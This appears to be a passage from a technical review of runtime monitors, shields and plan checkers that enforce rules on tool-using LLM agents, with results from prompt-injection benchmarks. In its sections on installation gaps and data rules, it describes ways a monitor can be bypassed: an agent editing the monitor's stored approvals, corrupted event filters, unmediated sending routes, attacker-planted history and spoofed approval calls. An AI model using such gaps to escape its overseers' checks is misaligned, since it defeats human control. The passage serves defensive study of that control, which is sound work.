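In the second trace, the agent swaps two digits. A rule that only required some check before any cancellation would have allowed the call. The formula catches the mistake because the same r appears on both sides of the arrow.

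F1 as written has a gap, though. If the agent checks booking 17 on Monday and again on Wednesday, and the second check returns "flown", ⧫ notFlown(17) remains true because of Monday's result. The operator S ("since") fixes this:

□ ∀r. (cancel(r) → (¬flown(r) S notFlown(r)))

Now some check on the booking must have returned "not flown", and no later check on it can have returned "flown". The monitor removes a booking from its set when a new check returns "flown".

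The agent might also check once on Monday and cancel on Wednesday without checking again. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) handles this by giving every event a time and attaching time windows to temporal operators. With hours as the unit, ⧫[0,1] notFlown(r) requires a successful check within the last hour. The monitor must then store the time of the latest successful check on each booking, but it can delete entries more than an hour old.

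### What rules can express and what the monitor must store

The simplest of four designs gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) in roughly these terms. For F1, the trigger would be a proposed cancellation, the condition that no successful check on this booking is on record, and the response to block the call. The monitor stores whatever the conditions need, which might be a single flag. For F1, however, a flag meaning "the agent has made a check" would let cancel(71) through, so the airline would need one flag per booking and code to maintain them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that some AgentSpec rules take history into account, and that careful encoding could extend AgentSpec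 further.

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, whose rule language has order built in. F1 would look roughly like this:

```
Before(cancel(booking = r1), True,
       check(booking = r2),
       r1 == r2 && output == "not flown")
```

The agent may cancel a booking only if an earlier check on that booking returned "not flown". "True" makes the rule apply to all cancellations, and replacing "True" with a condition would limit the rule to some of them. Agent-C keeps the whole trace, including each call's arguments, its result and the relevant state of the tools just before the call.

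Agent-C can use the tools' state as well as old results. In one of the paper's examples, a shop may refund a purchase only to the original payment method or a gift card. The trace might not contain the original method, so Agent-C looks it up in the order database. Likewise, the airline could have Agent-C look up at the moment of cancellation whether a booking has flown. This would avoid the problem with Monday's check, provided no other program changes the booking between the lookup and the cancellation.

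With an open-weight model, Agent-C checks each call while the model is generating it. It has the model produce a tool name and then the arguments. When the call is complete, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of that trace could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, it discards the call and makes the model generate again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Commercial providers don't expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C rejects finished calls that break the rules and prompts again. If it runs out of attempts, it records an error visible to the model instead of calling the tool.

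Looking for a possible continuation also lets Agent-C handle O1. After a cancellation, the agent can still pay the refund, so the solver finds a continuation and the session goes on. If the agent tries to finish without paying, no continuation is left. Agent-C then marks the session as ending in error, but it cannot pay the refund itself.

FORGE stores a graph instead of a list. Each node is an event, such as a message, a tool call or a result, and an edge from one event to another means that the second may depend on the first. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". With the names simplified, F1 could be:

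```
DependsOn(a, e) :- Edge(e, a).
DependsOn(a, e) :- Edge(d, a), DependsOn(d, e).
Checked(a, r)   :- DependsOn(a, e), Result(e, "check", r, "not flown").
Deny(a)         :- Cancel(a, r), not Checked(a, r).
```

The second line refers to itself, so the rule can follow a chain of dependencies of any length. Following dependencies matters most when several agents work at the same time. Suppose one airline agent checks booking 17 and another tries to cancel it without having heard from the first. The cancellation does not depend on the check, even though the check happened first. A monitor with one time-ordered trace would allow the cancellation, but FORGE would block it.

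FORGE cannot determine which messages influenced a model's output, so it draws an edge from every message in the context. Extra edges may cause stronger blocking under a rule such as "do not email outsiders if untrusted text influenced the message", but they can only make the monitor more lenient under a rule like F1, which needs an earlier event to permit the action. Palumbo and colleagues call extra edges conservative because they may cause stronger blocking, which is true only for the first kind of rule.

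Datalog as FORGE uses it has no built-in notion of time, so a limit of three refunds an hour would require tracking timestamps manually. MFOTL has such limits built in, and MonPoly is an established monitor for it. In one example from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent may export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. The user consents at hours 0 and 50. MonPoly accepts an export at hour 12, reports a violation for one at hour 48, and accepts another at hour 60. The researchers wrote this log themselves, so the example illustrates the language but does not test an agent.

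| Design | What its rules can refer to | What it stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | the proposed call and whatever facts its conditions look up | the flags or records those conditions need |
| Agent-C | the order of calls, their arguments and results, and the tools' state | the full trace, with a snapshot of relevant state for each call |
| PCAS / FORGE | chains of dependency, including between agents | a graph of all recorded events and their dependencies |
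| MFOTL with MonPoly | data in earlier events, time windows and counts | past values that can still affect a verdict |

MonPoly used only 8 to 14 megabytes of memory in the replays by Kekatos and colleagues, but their logs were short, and the longest ones included repeated copies of the same events.

### Results with live agents

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline and a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and added 17 adversarial scenarios to each domain, such as a customer trying to cancel someone else's order. They ran each test three times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent kept to the policy:

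| Agent | Retail | Airline | Retail, adversarial | Airline, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no monitor | 93.0 | 70.0 | 23.5 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5, no monitor | 91.9 | 71.3 | 70.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no monitor | 37.7 | 35.3 | 70.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1 | 79.3 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Any of the three with Agent-C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An adversarial customer got Claude Sonnet 4.5 to carry out a harmful sequence of calls in 5 of the 17 retail scenarios without a monitor and in none with Agent-C.

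The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because the researchers translated the benchmark's policies into Agent-C's language and Agent-C then refused every call that broke the translated policies. The results confirm that the enforcement works, but the conformance score might not have revealed a mistake in the translation. The list of harmful sequences is a more independent test, but it has only 17 scenarios per domain. The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on how well the researchers wrote rules for a rival system. Newer models might break fewer rules without a monitor.

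Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in several settings. In one, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document that contained instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. When its only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data, it sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent none under any of three policy configurations. In another setting, GPT-4.1 agents assessed the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before consulting an American database of drug labels. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without the monitor and none with it.

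The largest test used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and put a GPT-4o agent through 949 attacked runs five times. When the agent's only defence was a repeat of the user's request after each batch of tool results, 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A FORGE policy that traced the source of each action's arguments cut this to 0.9%, but the agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.2% excluding attacks whose calls FORGE had blocked. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this setup.

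The drug-label and AgentDojo policies both depended on earlier events. An approval was valid only in the agent session that had obtained it, and a payment could depend on how the agent had learned the account number. There is less evidence from live agents for MonPoly. Kekatos and colleagues mention Maris, a system that calls MonPoly while agents run, but its designers tested it only on three of their own applications, with 20 artificial queries each.

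### Generic rules on recorded attacks

Writing a separate policy for every application takes effort, so Kekatos and colleagues investigated how well a few general rules would work instead. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, without running an agent or language model. The study therefore measures whether a rule fires on a recorded action, but not whether a live agent would have found another way to do damage after being blocked.

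The recordings came from three collections. Those from AgentDojo were mainly GPT-4o runs without any defence. These comprised 123 benign runs and 6,680 attacked runs, of which 1,931 ended in a successful attack. STAC contains 483 attack chains in which each call looks harmless until the last one completes the attack. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of which people had labelled unsafe.

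The five rules all have the same form. For destructive actions, the rule is:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

Kekatos and colleagues call these rules obligations, but each one forbids an action until somebody has approved it, much as F1 forbids a cancellation until there has been a check. A script sorted the recorded calls into types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names. On AgentDojo, the rules fired as follows:

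| Type of action | Examples | Fired on successful attacks | Fired on benign runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Destructive | delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Financial | transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating or configuring a device or system | set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

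The protection rule never fired because AgentDojo has no tools of that type. On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful call in 347 chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked algorithm and one that uses a different method, flagged the same 347 chains. MonPoly therefore almost certainly evaluated the formulas correctly, but the agreement doesn't show whether the formulas are good rules.

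The rules fired on 36 of only 123 benign runs, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 22.0% to 37.8%. Results also varied by domain. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but fired on 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel tasks, they caught only 16.5% of successful attacks and fired on 11.1% of benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls automatically.

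On R-Judge, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful content, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, which does not show up in the sequence of tool calls.

A warning is more useful if it comes before the damage:

| First warning | AgentDojo, successful attacks | STAC chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the harmful call | 1,012 (52.4%) | 57 (11.8%) |
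| At the harmful call | 342 (17.7%) | 297 (61.5%) |
| Never | 577 (29.9%) | 129 (26.7%) |

The first two STAC figures add up to 354, seven more than the 347 above, because in seven chains a rule fired on an earlier call but not on the last one. Early warnings on AgentDojo typically came one call before the harmful one. A warning at the harmful call is early enough for enforcement, but passive monitoring requires an earlier one.

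The share of early warnings on AgentDojo probably overstates how well the rules predicted attacks. An attacked agent is usually also working on the user's task, and the rules flag many legitimate payments and emails. Some early warnings may therefore have been about harmless actions that happened to come before the harmful ones.

### Why the history made so little difference

The formulas refer to the past, but the recordings contain almost no past events of the right kind. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o includes an explicit approval. Without one, ⧫ approved(a) is always false, and the condition for a violation shrinks:

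destructive(a) ∧ ¬⧫ approved(a) = destructive(a)

The rule then fires on every destructive action, as a list of forbidden words would. This also explains why detection and false alarms rise together. In a banking task, for example, both the attacker and the customer want the agent to transfer money, so a rule that flags every transfer catches the attack but also flags the customer's legitimate request.

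In AgentDojo, the user sends a single message at the start and has no later opportunity to approve anything, so no parser could have recovered the missing approvals. STAC allows several user messages, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful call. None of the three collections records times, so we cannot use them to test a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

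Approvals are common in other kinds of recordings. Kekatos and colleagues found an approval before the first change to the data in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs, where the policy requires the agent to ask the customer first. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they could not use it to measure how many the rules would catch. The detection rates from AgentDojo and STAC are therefore little guide to how rules with a working approval condition would perform.

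A recorded approval may not be a real one. In one STAC chain, the agent calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes data. The script counted the first call as an approval, so the rule did not flag the attack. An earlier version of the script matched the approval keyword "ack" in `invite_user_to_slack` and then suppressed all later warnings in the run. Fixing that match and some errors with read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

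### Rules that bind data

Although AgentDojo lacks approvals, its recordings do contain account numbers and email addresses, which allowed a better test of history. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The sequence of tools is identical, so a rule has to compare the data:

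□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ⧫ knownPayee(p))

This has the same structure as F1, with a payee in place of a booking. A similar rule for office tasks requires that the recipient of an email has already appeared in a contact field, such as the sender or participant of an earlier item. The table compares each rule with the generic one it replaces:

| Rule | Fired on successful attacks | Fired on benign runs |
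| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking: any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms in banking but missed 53 attacks that the generic rule had flagged. Dividing the detection rate by the benign rate gives a rough measure of how well a rule separates attacks from normal work. This ratio rose from 1.80 to 2.92 in banking and from 2.79 to 3.61 in the office tasks.

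These figures are uncertain because they come from only 25 benign banking runs and 46 office runs, so the researchers also pooled recordings from many models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 office runs. Neither rule could add false alarms, because each fires only when its generic version would also fire. The pooled runs repeat the same tasks with different models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be. Still, the payee rule reduced false alarms for 20 of 22 models and made no difference for the other two.

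The improvement is smaller when all the rules run together, because a benign run that no longer triggers the payee rule may still trigger another. Across all four AgentDojo domains, adding both data rules reduced the share of benign runs that triggered a rule from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.4%. Attackers can also write part of the history that the data rules depend on. In the replays, one planted line usually made an attacker's account look familiar until the researchers tightened the definition of a known payee.

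## What a monitor can guarantee whatever the planner does

Agent-C kept three very different models within their translated policies in every run. A short proof shows why a blocking monitor can do this for any planner. The proof does not show that the policy is good, and it depends on five assumptions that a real installation may not meet.

### The proof

Let P be the set of traces that comply with the rules, and let τa be the trace τ followed by the event a. The assumptions are:

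1. P is a safety property, so every violation shows at a definite point in the trace and nothing can repair it afterwards.
2. The empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet, is in P.
3. Mediation is complete. Every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect, and the monitor also sees the relevant events that it cannot block.
4. The monitor evaluates correctly. When the agent proposes a after τ, the monitor releases a only if τa is in P.
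5. An event that the monitor cannot block, such as a fraud alert, never turns a compliant trace into a violating one.

It follows, by induction on the number of events, that every trace the agent produces is in P. The empty trace is in P. Suppose τ is in P and a happens next. If the monitor cannot block a, then τa is in P by the fifth assumption. If it can, a happened only because the monitor released it, so τa is again in P. This covers every finite trace. Every infinite trace is also in P, because any violation would appear in a finite prefix.

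This argument treats the planner only as a source of proposals and covers every proposal it could make. It therefore holds whether the planner is a trained network, a random number generator or a model that an attacker controls through prompt injection. The airline can also replace its model without repeating the proof, but would have to repeat any test of how often the model breaks F1.

The proof does not show that the agent is useful, since an agent whose every call the monitor blocks still complies with F1. The guarantee is also the same whether the monitor refuses a single call or shuts the agent down. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the starting point for most later theory on this subject, assumed that the monitor terminates the program. He also considered letting the monitor notify the program instead, so that the program could try another step, and found that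 this option does not change which rules a monitor can enforce.

### Gaps in the installation

Mediation tends to fail through a route that nobody thought of. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. An agent with a command line has many ways to send a message, which is another reason to give agents narrow tools.

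A monitor that saves time by pausing the agent only at certain events needs a filter to pick them out, and Schneider warns that a program able to corrupt the filter can get around the monitor. Corrupting the stored history or the rules can have the same effect. If a coding agent runs on the same machine and under the same user account as its monitor, it may be able to edit the file in which the monitor records past approvals. Schneider requires isolation, meaning the agent must have no way to write to the monitor's state.

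Even an isolated monitor can evaluate a call against the wrong trace. Suppose a rule allows at most one refund per booking, and the agent issues two calls to refund(17) at the same time. If the monitor checks both against a history that contains no refund, it releases both and the airline pays twice. To prevent this, the monitor has to decide such calls one at a time. A fraud alert can also arrive after the monitor has released a refund but before the payment goes through. Cassar notes that runtime adaptation takes effect in time only if the monitor briefly synchronises with the components it changes.

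The monitor also needs the relevant facts when it decides. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that for this reason no single layer of checks can make an LLM agent safe, and that such agents need three separately certified layers. In their example, a caregiver sends a service robot to rooms 12, 15 and 18. A check before the robot sets off can compare its plan with the caregiver's instructions and the house rules. A second check needs current information about the building to find that room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. A third must run while the robot moves to tell whether it keeps to the speed limit in a dim corridor.

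The example shows that one check at the start is not enough. It supports three separate layers less strongly, because a single monitor that makes a new decision at every action can use each fact as it becomes available. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could carry out the three stages internally, but they regard that as the same architecture with its boundaries hidden.

### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

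Schneider showed that the kind of monitor he studied can enforce only safety properties. He also noticed that it cannot enforce all of them. A rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation shows as soon as the time is up. The monitor cannot enforce this rule, because time keeps passing after it halts the program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it takes one step too many.

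*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe. The second group includes clock ticks, failures and, often, an administrator's decisions, such as giving a user a new role.

A monitor can enforce some rules with time limits but not others. One rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can enforce the rule by blocking logins until enough time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After a request and three ticks of the clock, the trace still complies, because the delivery could come before the next tick. If a fourth tick comes first, the trace breaks the rule, and the monitor could not prevent that tick. For the same reason, a monitor cannot enforce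 a promise to refund passengers within 24 hours.

Basin and colleagues call a rule enforceable if some monitor can stop every violation without ever blocking a compliant action. Provided a program can recognise which finite traces are possible at all, they prove that such a monitor exists if and only if:

- every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, and that does not end in an event the monitor can only observe;
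- a program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one;
- the empty trace complies.

The "only if" half is useful to rule writers because it means that no monitor of the same kind can enforce a rule that fails one of these conditions. The airline has to reword the rule, give the monitor control over more events, or accept a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless behaviour. For the delivery rule, a monitor could prevent late deliveries by refusing every request, but this would also prevent punctual ones.

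A rule can fail the condition on the empty trace because of how it is worded. "Every session begins with a privacy notice" is false of a session in which the agent has done nothing, and the monitor has no action to block. A monitor can enforce the rule if it is reworded as "The agent does nothing else before the privacy notice", which is true of the empty trace. A monitor attached halfway through a session may also start with a rule already broken, for example if the agent has cancelled a booking without checking it.

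Basin and colleagues show how software can test whether a rule is enforceable and, if it is, build the monitor automatically. Their method works for rules written as finite-state automata or in a temporal logic with time limits. The test is PSPACE-complete for automata and for formulas without time limits, and EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with them. It can therefore take a lot of computation in the worst case, but this should matter little for rules as short as the airline's. Their logic has no variables like the r in F1, so the airline would need a copy of the rule for every booking. They also prove that no general test exists for pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack to a finite-state automaton.

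A rule about undoing work requires a stack. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and after any failure it must cancel whatever it has booked, in reverse order, before doing anything else. Basin and colleagues analyse a rule of this form. A monitor can enforce the rule if it controls failures. If it can only observe them, a second failure partway through the cancellations breaks the rule, even though there was no earlier step the monitor should have blocked.

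### Obligations and the end of the session

Without its deadline, O1 would require only that the agent eventually refund a cancelled booking, which is a liveness property. Even if the agent cancels booking 17 and then makes a thousand other calls without refunding it, the trace does not violate the rule, because the refund could be the next call. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot add the missing refund.

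A monitor could treat any unpaid cancellation as an immediate violation, because the agent might stop at any moment. Under Schneider's analysis, it must do so if traces that end with a cancellation unpaid count as violations. The monitor would then block cancel(17), even for an agent that was about to pay.

O1 as the airline wrote it has a deadline, the end of the session, and this makes it a safety property:

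□ (close → ∀r. ¬(¬refund(r) S cancel(r)))

Whenever the session closes, no booking may exist that the agent has cancelled and not refunded since. The monitor keeps a set D of bookings with a refund outstanding. It adds r to D after cancel(r), removes r after refund(r), and blocks the closing of the session while D contains anything. The choice of deadline determines whether this works:

| The agent must refund a cancelled booking ... | Event that completes a violation | What a blocking monitor can do |
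| --- | --- | --- |
| eventually | none | nothing, unless it blocks the cancellation |
| within 24 hours | a tick of the clock | report the violation |
| within its next five tool calls | the fifth call, if none of the five was the refund | block that call |
| before the session closes | the closing of the session | keep the session open |

The drawback of the last version is that the airline's agent can cancel a booking and then do nothing, and the monitor will hold the session open indefinitely. Schneider describes a similar case in which the only action a seller may take after a customer pays is to provide the service, but the seller can still stop altogether and keep the money.

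After a fraud alert, even a willing agent can get stuck. Schneider shows that several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so the airline can write and check each rule separately. Suppose one monitor enforces F2 by blocking the unapproved refund, and another enforces O1 by keeping the session open. Neither rule is ever broken, but if no supervisor answers, the passenger is never paid.

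The arrangement also depends on who controls when the session closes. If the airline's server drops idle connections by itself, the monitor can only observe the closing, and O1 is no more enforceable than the 24-hour version.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, which they called edit automata. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For O1, a monitor could hold back cancel(17) until the agent also calls refund(17) and then carry out both, or it could let the cancellation through and issue the refund itself.

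Both approaches are awkward with an LLM agent. If the monitor delays cancel(17), it still has to return a truthful result to the agent, perhaps that the cancellation will go through once the agent has submitted the refund. Delaying the call fails if the agent needs the result of the cancellation to work out the refund. If the monitor pays the refund itself, it needs the amount, the credentials and a payment service that responds, so the guarantee then depends on that service too. Paying the refund after a fraud alert would also break F2.

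### Why a monitor cannot enforce secrecy exactly

Suppose the airline's agent can look up whether a passenger is under investigation and must not reveal the answer. One possible agent asks every passenger to phone the airline, and another asks only those under investigation. For a passenger under investigation, both produce the same trace: the lookup returns "yes", and the agent sends "please phone us". Only the second agent reveals the secret, but a monitor that judges by the trace must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

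Schneider observes that whether information flows from one value to another in a given run depends partly on what happens in other possible runs. Secrecy is therefore a condition on the whole set of traces a program can produce, and it cannot be expressed as a test applied to each trace separately. The planner-independent proof cannot establish secrecy, because what the message reveals depends on what the planner would have sent to somebody else.

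A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. The crudest version blocks all messages to passengers once the agent has looked up an investigation. Schneider represents a rule of this kind as an automaton with two states, one before the agent reads a file and one after, and allows no sending in the second. Label tracking, which a later section discusses further, is more selective. The system marks the result of the lookup and everything that depends on it, and blocks only marked messages.

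Either way, the monitor also blocks an agent that sends everyone the same text. The rule must also apply whatever the lookup returned. If the monitor blocked only messages about passengers under investigation, the missing messages would reveal who those passengers were.

### Looking ahead with a shield

A monitor that checks only whether the next action breaks a rule will allow cancel(17) in normal mode, even though a fraud alert could then make it impossible to satisfy both O1 and F2. A shield prevents this by allowing only actions after which the agent can still follow the rules whatever happens.

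In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues develop shielding for programs that learn by trial and error. They derive the shield from a specification in temporal logic, and it corrects the learner's action only when that action would violate the specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that such programs inevitably try unsafe actions while they explore, which hinders their use where mistakes are dangerous. A shield can protect against these mistakes before the program has learned anything, because its protection does not depend on how good the program's choices are.

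To compute one for the airline, we assume that its server closes every session a few minutes after a fraud alert and that the monitor cannot prevent this. A supervisor may or may not approve the refund before then. The agent and its environment take turns, and the agent has already checked that the booking is unused.

| State | Agent's move | Possible next states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N0: normal mode, nothing owed | wait | N0, R0 |
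| | cancel | N1, R1 |
| N1: normal mode, refund owed | refund | N0, R0 |
| | wait | N1, R1 |
| R0: restricted mode, nothing owed | wait | R0, E |
| | cancel | R1, A1, X |
| R1: restricted mode, refund owed, no approval | wait | R1, A1, X |
| | refund | X |
| A1: restricted mode, refund owed and approved | refund | R0, E |
| | wait | A1, X |

E is a session that has ended with nothing owed, and X means that the agent has broken a rule. Start with the set W₀ of all states except X. Then repeatedly remove any state in which every move available to the agent could lead out of the set:

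Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some move in s keeps every possible next state in Wₖ}

E always stays in the set, since nothing more can happen there. The first round removes R1, because waiting may end in X and an unapproved refund certainly does. The second round removes nothing. In N0 and R0 the agent can wait, and in N1 and A1 it can pay. The result is

W = {N0, N1, R0, A1, E}

W is the greatest fixed point of this procedure, the largest set that another round leaves unchanged. The agent can follow the rules forever from any state in W, but from any other state, some sequence of events can force a violation.

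The shield releases a move only if all its possible next states are in W. Cancelling in either N0 or R0 may lead to R1, so the shield always blocks it. The pairwise test had already flagged O1 and F2 as a possible conflict, and the fixed point shows that the agent can be certain of avoiding that conflict only if it never cancels a booking.

An agent that never cancels anything obeys all five rules. But the airline presumably wants it to cancel bookings, so we add a rule, O2, requiring it to carry out every valid cancellation request before the session ends. Once a passenger makes such a request, the agent can no longer be sure of keeping the rules. If it cancels, an alert may follow and the session may close before anybody approves the refund, but if it waits, an alert may lead to the session closing with the request still open. Researchers call such a set of rules unrealizable, meaning that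 no strategy can satisfy it in every possible course of events. A better model would not help, because the problem lies in the rules and the situations they have to cover.

The table also helps find a repair. If a supervisor always gave approval before the session closed, waiting in R1 could no longer lead to X, so R1 would stay in W and cancelling in normal mode would be safe. The airline could instead stop its server from closing sessions in which a refund is owed, but some of those sessions might then never end. Or it could replace the two tools with one that cancels and refunds in a single step, so that no alert could come between them. In normal mode this needs neither a supervisor nor an open session, so it is probably the best of the three. In restricted mode, F2 would still require approval before the agent could use the combined tool, and O2 would need an exception for requests that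 nobody approves.

The proof for blocking monitors also works for shields, with "the current state is in W" replacing "the trace is in P". The fifth assumption holds automatically because the shield accounts for every possible response before it releases a move. However, the session must start in W, and the airline must compute one shield for all its rules together, since two separate shields can each allow the agent a safe move without having any safe move in common.

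### What the shield has to know

An ordinary monitor for F1 needs only the rule and the trace. A shield also needs a model of the agent's environment that lists the relevant states, the agent's possible moves and every event that may follow each move. The model does not need to include how likely those events are. The shield above would therefore block cancellations even if only one in a million led to an alert. Shields that use probabilities can avoid this, but their guarantee is weaker.

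The shield may block safe actions if the model includes an event that can never occur, but the guarantee fails if the model leaves out an event that can. For example, a model without fraud alerts would make cancelling look safe, and the airline would discover the dead end only when it affected a passenger.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that a shield needs to know which actions lead to which dangerous states, and that this is inherently impossible in the environments of LLM agents. The argument is convincing for an agent that browses the open web and runs its own programs, because nobody could list what may follow each action, but less so for an agent with a few narrow tools. The airline's model, for example, can leave out the passenger's wording and the agent's reasoning because neither affects whether a refund is owed. Even then, the model's size can be a problem, since twenty bookings,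 each of which may or may not have a refund owed, give more than a million combinations.

The shield must also determine which state the session is in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* covers cases where the shield can observe the state only partly. It adds a state estimator, which uses the observations so far and a partial model to work out which states the system may be in. To keep the guarantee, the shield can then allow only moves that are safe in all of those states. For example, if fraud alerts went to a security team and never reached the monitor, any session might already be in restricted mode, so the monitor would have to block every unapproved refund.

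## Verifying a plan before the agent acts

A shield has to allow for everything an agent might do. If the agent writes down a plan first, a checker only has to examine that plan. If the plan cancels a booking but leaves out the refund, the checker can reject it before the passenger loses the seat. Plan verification means proving before execution that every run a plan allows satisfies the rules. Engineers of self-adaptive systems faced a similar task, because their programs also work out new behaviour while running, sometimes with algorithms that nobody can verify directly.

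### Checking a new configuration

Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues illustrate their Restore Invariant Approach with a production cell of three robots (_Formal Modeling and Verification of Self-* Systems Based on Observer/Controller-Architectures_, 2013). The robots drill a hole in each workpiece, then insert a screw, then tighten it. Every robot has the tools for all three jobs but uses one at a time. When a drill breaks, a controller works out which robot should now use which tool.

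The cell can work properly as long as a condition called the invariant holds:

(∀ t ∈ T. ∃ k. tool(k) = t) ∧ (∀ k. tool(k) ∈ working(k))

T is the set of tools that the workpieces in the cell need, tool(k) is the tool assigned to robot k, and working(k) is the set of tools that robot k can use. In words, each necessary tool is assigned to a robot, and no robot is assigned a broken one.

At design time, the engineers prove that robots with a correct assignment apply the tools in the right order, that they stand still during a reassignment, and that the controller restarts them only when the invariant holds again. They also prove that a short program, the result checker, accepts an assignment if and only if it satisfies the invariant. At run time, the checker examines each assignment the controller's algorithm produces, forwards correct ones to the robots, and blocks the rest. It can also return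 the violated constraints so that the algorithm can try again.

None of these proofs depends on the algorithm. It can be a constraint solver, a genetic algorithm or a learned model, and the operator can replace it while the cell is running. But nobody has proved that the algorithm will find a correct assignment. If the last drill breaks, no correct assignment exists, and the cell stays safely idle.

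For an LLM agent, the plan corresponds to the new assignment and the language model to the unverified algorithm. But the guarantee for the robot cell also relies on a proof that the robots carry out their assignment, and no such proof exists for a language model carrying out a plan. Plans are also harder to check than assignments. The result checker evaluates one formula, whereas a plan's later steps may depend on tool results that do not exist yet, so a verifier has to consider every possible result.

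Verifying a plan before the agent acts can take too long for a running system. *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (Gamble, 2019) tests two model checkers, PRISM and Uppaal, which explore every reachable state of a model. The test program moves a traveller across a grid without meeting enemies or running out of fuel. PRISM took about two seconds per proposed change to check three requirements. Uppaal took less than half a second on a simplified model, but on the full model it ran out of memory for three of the four changes. Gamble also tried estimating how much a change would disturb the original proof. This took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per change, but it gave a poor score to one change that both model checkers had passed. Dantas and colleagues report that model checking LLM plans also becomes intractable as the plans grow longer and involve more kinds of action.

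### Plans without branches

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM to check everyday plans written by GPT-4, such as a cooking schedule for a dinner party. A language model translates the user's wishes into rules written as temporal formulas, then translates the formulas back into English for the user to confirm. It also translates the plan into PRISM's input language. PRISM reports which rules the plan breaks, and GPT-4 has three attempts in total to produce a valid plan. Users can set how strictly each rule applies. Breaking a hard rule invalidates the plan, while breaking a soft one produces a notice. VeriPlan also checks softer rules less often.

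Because users confirm only an English paraphrase, they can miss a mistake in the formula. One of VeriPlan's templates is supposed to stop a cook from browning meatballs before mixing the ingredients:

G (¬brown U mix)

G means "always" and U means "until". If mixing is a single event, this formula also forbids browning the meatballs after mixing, because the cook would always have to wait for another mixing first.

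In a study with 12 participants, model checking improved ratings of the plans and the system. The ratings do not measure how often the plans were correct.

VeriPlan's plans are linear (fixed sequences of steps). The airline's agent could write "check(17), cancel(17), refund(17)", but this plan is right only if the check returns "not flown", which the agent doesn't know when it writes the plan. It needs a plan with steps for each possible result.

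### Plans as guarded transition systems

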